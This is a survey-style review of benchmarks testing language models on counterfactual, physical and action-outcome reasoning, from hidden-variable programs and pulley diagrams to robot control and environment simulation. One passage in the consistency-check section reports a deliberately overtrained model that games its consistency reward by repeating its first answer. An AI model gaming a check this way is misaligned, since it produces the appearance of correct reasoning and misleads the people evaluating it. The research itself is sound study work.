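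In a typical program, the hidden number *r* is between 2 and 8. If the input is above 15, the program adds *r* to it when *r* is less than 5 and multiplies it by *r* otherwise. If the input is 15 or less, the program subtracts the input from *r*. Suppose the input was 20 and the output was 23. Multiplying 20 by 5 or more would give at least 100, so the program must have added *r*, and *r* must be 3. With the same *r* and an input of 10, the output would have been 3 − 10 = −7.

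The researchers also wrote an easier version of each question that reveals *r*, so the model has to run the program with a new input but doesn't have to infer anything from the first run. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when *r* was hidden, even for strong models of 2025 such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Sometimes several values of the hidden *r* fit the first output, and the model had to list every possible answer. The table gives the share of questions with *r* hidden that each model answered exactly right.

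| Model | Nested conditions | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 74% | 42% |

Both versions use the same program, so this comparison shows fairly clearly that inferring the hidden number causes much of the difficulty. It doesn't show that the models lack the idea of holding *r* fixed, because working backwards from an output takes more calculation than running a program forwards. Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every possible value of *r* as a typical failure, although it is a good method when there are only seven values.

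They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programs with simple conditions. Reinforcement learning raised its score on programs with three hidden numbers from 18% to 36% and improved its answers to word problems with a hidden quantity, so at least part of the skill seems to carry over from code to ordinary language. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions raised its score on programs with three hidden numbers only to 23% and made it slightly worse at loops.

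### Open-ended what-if questions

Most real what-if questions don't come with a causal graph or a program. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of them in WhatIfBench, drawing on websites about alternate history, fictional worlds and odd scientific hypotheticals. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. Such questions, for example what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, have no single right answer, so the test scores the explanation.

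GPT-5.4 judged each answer in two ways. For the link score, it split the answer into separate claims, listed the causal links between them, and checked whether the answer clearly stated each link. The link score is the share of links that passed. For the rubric score, it rated the answer from 1 to 10 on requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 0 to 100.

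| Model | Link score | Rubric score | Final score | Weak answers that drift from the premise | Weak answers with a causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 30% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 39% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 36% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 39% | 60% |
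| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 39% | 67% |

The last two columns cover only answers with a final score below 60, and one answer can have several faults. An answer drifts from the premise if, for example, it starts without smartphones and later assumes that people have them. It has a causal gap if it doesn't connect a consequence to its supposed cause. The other faults are chains of consequences that break off, missing mechanisms and unmet requirements. Even among GPT-5.5's answers that scored below 60, 42% had a chain that broke off.

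Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning, but the scoring supports a narrower conclusion, that the answers often leave causal steps unstated. The models were told to answer carefully and directly but weren't asked to spell out every mechanism, so a model could lose points for omitting a step it could have explained. When GPT-5.5 was told to reason explicitly about causes, its final score rose from 64.6 to 67.3. Its link score rose by 11 points on history and society but fell by 9 on science and technology.

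The link score also doesn't measure whether a link is true. An answer that clearly argued for a false chain of causes could get full marks, though it might lose points on the rubric. Human reviewers judged about a tenth of the links GPT-5.4 extracted to be invalid. If the judge rejected those links, the model being tested lost points for the judge's mistake.

Some checks support the scoring. The six models kept the same ranking when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point. Answers that only restated the question scored 6 out of 100. The final scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans).

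WhatIfBench has no matching questions about things that really happened, so it lacks the comparison that made the base-nine sums informative. A model might leave out just as many steps when explaining the actual spread of smartphones. The ranking of the six models also closely follows a general index of model ability (rank correlation 0.94), so the test may largely measure how well a model writes long explanations.

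### Changing a premise and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* proposes a check that requires no correct answers, which its researchers call double counterfactual consistency. It works like the earlier consistency check on a patient who took a drug. The model goes through three steps, usually in one response:

1. It answers a question. If a shop sold 40 televisions, of which a quarter were smart TVs, an eighth were analogue and the rest were OLED, how many OLED televisions did it sell? The answer is 25.
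2. It changes a premise and answers again. If five more of the 40 had been smart TVs, the shop would have sold 20 OLED televisions.
3. It reverses the change and answers a third time. The answer should again be 25.

The model passes if the first and third answers match. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, passed the television problem but failed one about a child's 62 toys. It correctly worked out that 14 of them were bouncy balls, then changed the total to 70 and got 22. To reverse the change, it set the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six, which gave 16. Its arithmetic was right every time, so it failed the check because it had not restored the original situation.

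The study tested six small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On school mathematics problems, most were more often accurate than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. But inventing a change and reversing it are extra steps, and a model that solved the original problem by reasoning could still make a mistake in them. On short programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

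The researchers also used the check to improve answers. They had a model try again until its first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. They tested this on problems from *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a system that generates altered versions of existing test questions. Accuracy improved on most of the word problems with an added condition, but on altered programs it improved only for the Llama models and fell for the others.

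A failed check shows that at least one step went wrong. Passing proves much less, because the check doesn't test whether the second answer is correct. A model that ignored both changes and gave the same answer three times would still pass. A model that can see its first answer can also pass by copying it. The researchers found an example of this after deliberately training Llama 3.2 3B for too long with consistency as the reward. In the problem, a man aged 55 reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than someone else, and otherwise his age counts as zero. The model wrongly answered 55, failed to reverse its own change, and then repeated 55.

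Giving the model each step in a separate prompt, with only the previous answer, would prevent copying. Showing that the altered answer is right would still require a problem whose answer someone can calculate.

### Which comparisons separate the explanations

A model may fail on an altered question because it can't work out the consequences of the change, as one would expect if it had no causal model of the situation. It may also fail for other reasons, which different comparisons test for.

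| Possible reason for failure | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't work out the consequences | State all the facts and rules, using invented names | The model still fails |
| Memorised facts interfere | Use the same argument with true, invented and false premises | It fails mainly on the false ones |
| The model misreads the premise | Ask what the premise says | It fails this simpler question too |
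| The test is faulty | Reword the questions, or give them to a simple program | The score changes sharply, or the program does well |

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found clear signs that prior knowledge interfered with logical reasoning in 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models were on average 14 percentage points less accurate on logic problems that contradicted this knowledge than on problems that agreed with it. The gap stayed about the same as the arguments got longer, so difficulty with long arguments alone doesn't explain it.

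Interference seems much weaker in newer models that reason before answering. In 2026, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 94% of CLadder's questions with invented words and 95% of those that contradict common sense, though the model may have seen both sets in training because they have been public since 2023. Its answers on WhatIfBench still sometimes reverted to how the real world works, which suggests that keeping to a false premise is harder over a long explanation.

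A test that doesn't supply the relevant facts measures knowledge as well as reasoning, so missing knowledge can also look like poor reasoning. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) altered one link in the chain of events by which a drug treats a disease, and either supplied the facts or left the models to recall them. The models, which included o3 and o4-mini, did worse when the altered link was further along the chain, but they did considerably better on these questions when the prompt contained the facts.

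Some failures seem to result from too little calculation. *CTE-Bench* (2026) has models predict how software would behave after a change whose effects appear only later. In a small trial, DeepSeek V4-Flash got 54% of the affected steps right with reasoning off and 78% with it on. Like GPT-5.5's improvement on CLadder, this suggests that a model can have learned the rules it needs and still fail if it has to answer immediately.

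There is therefore only weak evidence that the strongest models tested in 2026 can't work out consequences at all, at least on short problems with stated rules. Inferring a hidden factor from what happened seems to be a more specific weakness, but the clearest evidence for it comes from 2025 models. Testing current models on the same programs, once with the hidden numbers concealed and once with them revealed, would show whether the weakness remains.

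## Tests of physical reasoning

Predicting what a falling glass will do requires knowledge of the physical world, and Yann LeCun thinks language models can't get enough of it from text. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI, which builds a different kind of world model. In July 2026, he told a conference in Paris that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

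### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun supports this with a calculation described in the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

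The two totals are roughly equal, so the calculation doesn't show that language models get too little data. The conclusion depends on the further claim that text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know and leaves a model without sound intuitions about physics, causes and space.

Counting bytes also exaggerates how much a child learns from vision, because most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier. A minute of looking at a kitchen table amounts to 120 megabytes, but a sentence saying that a glass stands two centimetres from the edge contains much of what matters in less than 100 bytes. People who are blind from birth get almost no visual data and still learn that a dropped glass breaks. But they can touch, push and drop things, so their case is stronger evidence against measuring learning in bytes than against the idea that learning physics takes contact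 with the world.

The strongest reply to LeCun is that people have written a great deal about how the physical world behaves. Textbooks, repair manuals and accident reports describe laws, experiments and failures, which is why Pearl came to think that text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. People probably write least about minor everyday details, such as how far a mug slides when someone nudges it.

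Current models also train on images and on code, some of which simulates physical systems. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that agents such as Claude evolved from language models but now handle other kinds of data. These models' results therefore can't directly show what a model can learn from text alone. They are more relevant to LeCun's broader claim, in Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

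### Pianos, pulleys and pinball

The simplest tests describe physical situations in words. Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), which Anna Ivanova and colleagues published in 2024, uses pairs of nearly identical descriptions. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is on his right, but if he turns right, it is on his left. A model has to match each beginning to the right ending, so it can't succeed just by preferring the more common sentence. The first version had 4,374 items in 11 areas, from social interactions to spatial relations. The study tested 20 open models, now several generations old, with up to 70 billion parameters. All of them did worse than people overall, and their scores varied widely between areas.

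Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, used a harder problem that psychologists had developed to study how people imagine machines. The task is to find a pulley system's mechanical advantage, which is the length of rope pulled divided by the distance the weight rises. With an advantage of 2, lifting the weight takes half the force but twice as much rope. Pulleys that only redirect the rope add no advantage, so finding the answer requires working out how the parts connect.

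The models received each diagram as source code rather than as an image. The code was in TikZ, a language that specifies drawings by listing shapes and their coordinates. The first of three studies used 810 diagrams with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff varied the number of redirecting pulleys, the height of the ceiling, the size of the pulleys and the thickness of the rope, and they added loose parts that belonged to no system. In the second study, the models had to choose whether a working system or a jumble of the same parts had the greater mechanical advantage. The third study replaced the jumble with a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight.

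| Model | Exact mechanical advantage (chance: 20%) | Working or jumbled (chance: 50%) | Working or subtly broken (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 80.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4V | 23.1% | 79.2% | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 71.3% | 55.3% |

Most of the models' exact answers were wrong, but their estimates rose with the true advantage, which explained 42% of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimates and only 4% in GPT-4V's. Ceiling height and rope thickness, which don't affect the advantage, made no measurable difference to the estimates, and pulley size made very little. The best predictor of a model's estimate was the number of pulleys in the system, not counting loose ones. When Robertson and Wolff controlled for this number and the other features, a higher true advantage predicted higher estimates only for GPT-4o. The models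 seem to have picked out the relevant parts and then mostly counted pulleys, a heuristic that works only to the extent that systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater advantage.

The second study suggests that the models could detect some of the connections between parts, since the two systems in each pair had the same number of pulleys. But their explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right. GPT-4, for example, chose the working system, but its explanation was that this system had more pulleys and a longer rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and rope length makes no difference. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models represented something about the layout that they didn't use in their written reasoning. The models may also have simply chosen the tidier diagram.

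The third study supports that simpler explanation. The two models averaged 50.8%, no better than guessing. Robertson and Wolff showed each pair in both orders, and a model that understood a pair should have got it right both times. Success on a pair in one order didn't predict success in the other, so GPT-4o's small lead over chance was probably luck. Robertson and Wolff's earlier account of the work, *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), reported 84% accuracy at telling working systems from jumbled ones and took this as evidence of hidden world models. It didn't include the third study, whose subtler comparison removed much of the support for that conclusion.

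In the third study, the models first had to reconstruct a drawing from a list of coordinates, which many people who understand pulleys would find difficult, so their failure doesn't show that they didn't understand the physics. Giving models pictures didn't solve the problem at the time. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports 155 experiments on 26 models that take both images and text. The models did worst on gears and liquids, and larger models did no better on these than smaller ones. Newer models have long since replaced all the models tested in these studies.

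*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Anthropic, includes tasks that a model can do with little or no vision. One is a new pinball game called TwinFlipper, in which the model operates the flippers and tries to keep the ball in the air. Bouncing the ball gently works better than hitting it as hard as possible. Every model did poorly when it chose each movement itself. When the models instead wrote a program to control the flippers, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did clearly better than the two versions before them.

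That improvement came almost entirely from later attempts. On the first try, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did no better than their predecessors, but they learned much more from seeing what went wrong. If they could have predicted the ball's motion accurately, their first programs should have been better too. However, even a physicist might need a few tries to find out how hard the flippers hit.

### Removing an object from a video

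Other tests use video, so they measure a model's perception as well as its physical reasoning. CLEVRER contains questions about five-second computer-generated videos of simple objects sliding and colliding on a flat surface. Some ask what caused an event, others what will happen after the video ends, and others what would have happened without a particular object. Each of these questions lists several possible events, and a model has to judge all of them correctly to get the question right.

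*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reasoned in words before answering with a system that first builds a simulation. Several programs find the objects in the video, reconstruct their shapes in three dimensions and track them. The system then searches for the starting speeds, friction, relative masses and bounciness that best reproduce the observed motion. To predict what would have happened without an object, it removes that object and runs the simulation again. Fitting the simulation to the video, removing the object and rerunning the simulation are Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question.

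| System | Causes | Prediction | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 36% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 86% | 51% |
| PhysMind, using Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 67% | 71% |

PhysMind beat GPT-5.5 by 19.25 percentage points on counterfactual questions but trailed it by 18.75 points on prediction. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can often predict what comes next by continuing motion that is already visible. If the video ends with a cube sliding towards a cylinder, the collision is easy to foresee. But if a sphere knocks the cube off course, the video doesn't show where the cube would have gone without the sphere or what it would have hit, so the model has to work out those events from the start.

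Another experiment supports this explanation. In 100 of the scenes, Yang and colleagues gave the answering model the objects' reconstructed paths but no simulation to run. Its accuracy was about the same as the full system's on predictions (61% versus 60%) but far lower on counterfactuals (16% versus 72%). So a detailed record of the actual motion was almost no help with counterfactual questions without a way to calculate what would have happened instead.

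GPT-5.5 received only eight still frames from each video, but they were the same frames for both kinds of question, so poor vision can't easily explain why it did so much better on prediction. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since random guessing also does better on prediction. When each listed event is scored separately, the gap is smaller, with GPT-5.5 getting 91% right on prediction and 77% on counterfactuals.

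The comparison also favours PhysMind because its developers supplied the laws of sliding and collision. The only change its simulator can make is to remove an object, which is exactly what CLEVRER's counterfactual questions require. The result isn't evidence that Gemini has an internal world model, because the simulation runs outside the network.

PhysMind's advantage nearly disappeared on Physion++, where a system has to infer mass, friction or bounciness from how objects move and predict whether two of them will touch. PhysMind got 60% of these yes-or-no questions right and GPT-5.5 got 58%, a difference of six questions out of 384. Both scores are only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The models tested with short programs in 2025 also had trouble inferring a hidden number from an outcome, and Physion++ adds the difficulty of measuring motion from video.

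### Controlling a robot

In robot tests, a model has to produce a physical result instead of describing one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine models control a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

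OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models could walk the robot to a goal without moving any of the packages in its way. But they put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts and never got any laundry into the washing machine.

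Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate program kept the robot balanced and that grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing its fingers. In an additional experiment, the models had to handle a dish that they knew was fragile. Seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once, although all of them could presumably have said that a fragile dish would break if a robot dropped it.

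Another test, Robots' Last Exam, consists of 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink, in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports that Fable 5.2 completed five of them when it controlled grippers that could float freely. None of the nine models tested completed any when controlling a simulated robot with a torso and arms. Objects follow the same physics in both versions, so the difference must come from the difficulty of controlling the body.

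Long tasks are also harder than short ones. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate steps when each began from a prepared starting point. On a test called LADDER, the best general models succeeded about a third of the time at tasks with eight to ten actions, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. Errors accumulate over a long task, so a model can score low even if it performs each step fairly well. For example, a model that succeeded at 90% of its actions would complete only 35% of ten-action tasks.

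### Knowing, seeing and computing

A model can fail a physical task because it doesn't know the relevant physics, because it misjudges the scene, or because it can't calculate the motion. In a robot task, it can also fail to carry out its plan.

There is little evidence that the strongest models lack general physical knowledge. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's results on 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best models built specifically for robots had the opposite strengths. Knowing how to arrange numbers isn't physical knowledge, so this result is better evidence of Astra's weakness in precise movement than of its knowledge of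 how objects behave.

Berman and colleagues provide better evidence about vision by replacing the camera images with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they couldn't read enough spatial detail from the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, so they were getting useful information from the images that the descriptions left out.

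Newer models still have trouble judging exactly where things are. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of attempts on a set of ten tasks that involved moving objects with a robotic arm. Its success rate rose to 32% when it could point a cursor at part of the camera image and ask which object was there and how far away. The cursor gives no information about physics and doesn't change how the arm works, so much of the original failure must have come from locating objects. Maps showing the distance of everything in view made little difference, perhaps because the models couldn't pick out the measurement they needed.

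In navigation, a compass reading helped every model tested with one. The main difficulty was keeping track of the robot's position, which is part of the state. Grok 4.1 Fast, an older model, mistakenly sent a real robot dog charging towards a glass door after seeing its target reflected there, and the researchers had to stop the robot.

PhysMind gives the clearest evidence that computing motion can be the obstacle, because giving a model the objects' paths didn't help it with counterfactuals until it could run the simulation. A navigation task without a camera suggests something similar. The models received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out all the robot's movements in advance. Most failed at first but improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even with 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that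 the models had learned a particular sequence of commands for the short course rather than a general way to plan.

More written reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.5's answers to formal causal questions but made little difference to most of the robot results. Continuous motion may be hard to calculate in words. The models may also have lacked measurements that they couldn't work out by reasoning.

Finally, some failures come from the controls. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software, and in all ten after a change that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. The model's knowledge of bottles did not change, so low scores on robot tests are weak evidence that a model lacks a world model,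 even in the behavioural sense.

High scores are also ambiguous, because a model that checks the camera after every small movement can correct its errors as it goes and needs to predict only a short way ahead. The corridor task is a better test of prediction because the model has no chance to look.

### What the results mean for LeCun's argument

The tests give some support to LeCun's claim that language models have poor physical and spatial intuitions. Current models lose track of where a robot is, misjudge distances and do much worse when they have to work out motion they haven't seen. Written descriptions also tend to leave out these kinds of detail. But the models had trained on images as well as text, so a lack of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

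For the same reason, their successes don't refute his claim about text alone. A fairer test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text and the other on text and video, and give both the same physics questions in words. If the second did much better, that would be evidence that models learn something about physics from video that they don't learn from text.

The results count more heavily against treating language models as a dead end. GPT-4o got 36% of CLEVRER's prediction questions right, and GPT-5.5 got 86%. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier general models mostly gave robots high-level instructions. Astra still pauses for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most robot work. This progress doesn't show that language models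 will reach human level, but it makes it harder to claim confidently that they never will.

LeCun also grants that language models are becoming very good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, but he denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence. This matters for physical prediction because a model that writes good code can write its own simulator. PhysMind shows how much a simulator can help, but people designed its simulator. A harder test would give a language model only the video and a programming environment, and let it decide which physical laws to include in its simulator.

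Training on physical data hasn't been enough by itself either. On LADDER, a leading robot-control model could move a single object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row, so it did worse than the best general models. LeCun's preferred design, V-JEPA, learns by building internal representations from video and spatial data. But none of these robot tests compared it with a language model, so they don't test his proposal.

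## Predicting the results of actions and experiments

PhysMind answered what-if questions by running a physics program. A language model can instead predict what happens next from a written description of a situation and an action. Researchers can check the prediction by carrying out the action. They can also ask a model to forecast the result of a scientific experiment and compare the forecast with the actual result.

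### Language models as simulators

Simulating an environment with a language model works as a loop:

1. Researchers describe the current state in text, such as a cup in a sink with the tap off.
2. An agent, usually another language model, proposes an action, such as turning on the tap.
3. The simulating model predicts the next state.
4. The researchers carry out the action in the real environment and compare the result with the prediction.

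To simulate several steps, researchers skip the comparison with the real environment and start each new prediction from the last predicted state. That environment is usually a text game or a test website, so they can always check what an action would have done.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday tasks and simple science. When an action changed something, GPT-4 predicted the complete new state at most 60% of the time. It was better at predicting direct effects, such as a tap turning on (up to 77%), than what the environment did next, such as a cup filling with water (up to 50%). Many of its errors involved arithmetic or scientific knowledge, as when predicting a temperature. On five games chosen because GPT-4 did worst on them, four of the researchers averaged 80%, compared with GPT-4's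 49%.

### What training on an environment adds

Newer work often trains the simulating model on records of the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). In each of the first four, they recorded between 40,000 and 70,000 attempts by GPT-4o. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to predict the environment's reply to each action. The table shows the share of replies that each model predicted word for word.

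| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The scoring counts a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently, which lowers the scores of models that haven't trained on the environment. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on TextWorld from 9% to 44%, but they probably taught it more about the wording of the game's replies than about how doors and keys work.

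The trained model's scores show what a language model can learn from records of actions and their results, which Zhu also distinguishes from what it has already learned from ordinary text. Qwen2.5-7B had already been trained on ordinary text, and the study had no comparison model with the same network trained from random weights, so we can't tell how much the text contributed.

The trained models also generalized to new rooms. When ALFWorld's layout or type of room was new, agents succeeded about as often in the simulated version as in the real one. The amount of training data needed depended on the environment. In the first three environments, accuracy improved little after about 20,000 records, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. WebShop needed about 70,000 records, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000. Only a limited number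 of things can happen in a household, whereas a shop search can return almost any list of products.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this kind of training on a much larger scale, with over ten million records from seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, websites and phones. The model reasons in writing before it predicts what the environment will return. It outperformed leading general models, though on a test that the same team built.

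Users can also tell Qwen-AgentWorld to alter the environment. In one example, a computer has only two gigabytes of free disk space and an agent tries to install a large program. The instruction specifies that the installation should fail, when it should fail and what the error message should be. Because the outcome is already given, following the instruction shows that users can control the simulation, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the effect of a full disk.

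Another approach gives an unchanged model organized notes on how the environment has behaved. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), such notes, combined with software that helps run the simulation, raised a GPT model's average score for predicting the next observation from 69.5 to 75.9. Scores also improved on command-line, web and programming tasks that the notes didn't cover. Some of the difference between trained and untrained simulators therefore seems to come from missing information about a particular environment rather than an inability to work out consequences.

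### How errors accumulate

A simulator that is right at nearly every step can still get most long simulations wrong. If it predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that *n* steps contain no error is

*p*ⁿ

| Accuracy per step | No errors in 10 steps | No errors in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
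| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The first row is roughly GPT-4's accuracy in the 2024 study. At 98% accuracy per step, which is close to the trained model's accuracy on SciWorld, almost two thirds of 50-step simulations would contain at least one error.

Real errors may not be independent. Suppose a simulator predicts every step correctly in nine runs out of ten, but only 80% of steps correctly in the tenth. Its average accuracy per step is also 98%, yet about 90% of its 50-step runs would contain no errors, because the mistakes are concentrated in a few hard cases.

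The formula also doesn't describe what happens after the first error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a small mistake can lead to larger ones. For example, if the simulator fails to record that the cup is in the sink, it will also mispredict where the water goes.

*CTE-Bench* measured both effects by having four models predict how software would respond to 40 successive calls, relying only on their own earlier predictions. In the median scenario, the first mistake came at the second or third call. After ten calls, no more than 9.8% of any model's runs were free of errors. If errors were independent, at most about one run in 10,000 would be free of errors after all 40 (0.098⁴). DeepSeek V4-Flash got 1.2% of its runs entirely right, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in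 the harder scenarios, though this was only three runs. Its score for individual responses fell from 67% over the first ten calls to 54% over the last twenty.

A plan can still work when the simulator makes some errors. Li and colleagues had agents carry out tasks entirely inside the trained simulator, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 62% when the agents acted in the real environment from the start. In WebShop, they succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 30%. The simulator couldn't predict which products the shop's search would return. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded almost as often as its direct attempts.

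The simulator was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one that produced its training data. When it was trained only on GPT-4o's attempts at SciWorld, the replayed actions of the weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded about half as often as GPT-4o-mini's direct attempts. This ratio rose to 0.81 when the training data came from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes had a similar problem, because their training data contained almost no wrong turns.

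Many tasks don't require long simulations, because an agent can correct itself after seeing the real result of each action, as in the robot tests. It needs to predict several steps ahead mainly when it can't rely on trial and error.

### Planning with a simulator

Buying a product in WebShop ends the task, and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. The version of *From Word to World* published in 2026 highlights this gain of 5.5 percentage points, which is only six more successes in 109 tasks (38 instead of 32). But all seven agents improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

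More checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but with up to 50 it was only 26%. Li and colleagues think that repeated checking lengthens the record and pushes the agent into unfamiliar behaviour. Another possible reason is that an agent that keeps checking until it gets a prediction of success will sometimes stop at a wrong one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this problem more generally. A planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome may find one that looks good only because the model's prediction is wrong.

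Learning to predict an environment can also help an agent that never runs a simulation. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict SciWorld's replies before training it to act there, and the published version of their paper reports a 15% gain over an agent that skipped the prediction training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training on prediction improved results on seven tests of agents. These gains fit the idea that an agent acts better when it knows what its actions do, but they don't show that the agent predicts each action's result before choosing it. The prediction training may simply have made it familiar with the environment's objects and commands.

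### What a randomised trial can check

Programmers wrote the rules of these games and websites, so a simulator only has to learn what they already knew. Experiments on people test predictions where nobody has written down the rules.

In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned at random, so forecasting the difference between the groups' average outcomes means forecasting the result of an intervention. But as the earlier coin example showed, a trial can't reveal what would have happened to any one person had they been in the other group.

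This limit also applies to "digital twins". In a 2026 project, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues use them to predict how people in job training would have done without it. Researchers can check these predictions against an untreated group, but only on average.

### Forecasting how people respond

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. Researchers in such experiments typically show different messages to different groups and compare their answers to the same question. GPT-4 simulated how a variety of Americans would answer after each message, and the difference between the average simulated answers was its forecast. Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, and they did at least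 as well as human forecasters' predictions.

The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also tests 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a forecaster that predicted twice the true size of every effect would still have a perfect correlation. Researchers can use such forecasts to choose the most promising of several messages, but not to decide whether that message would work well enough to be worth paying for.

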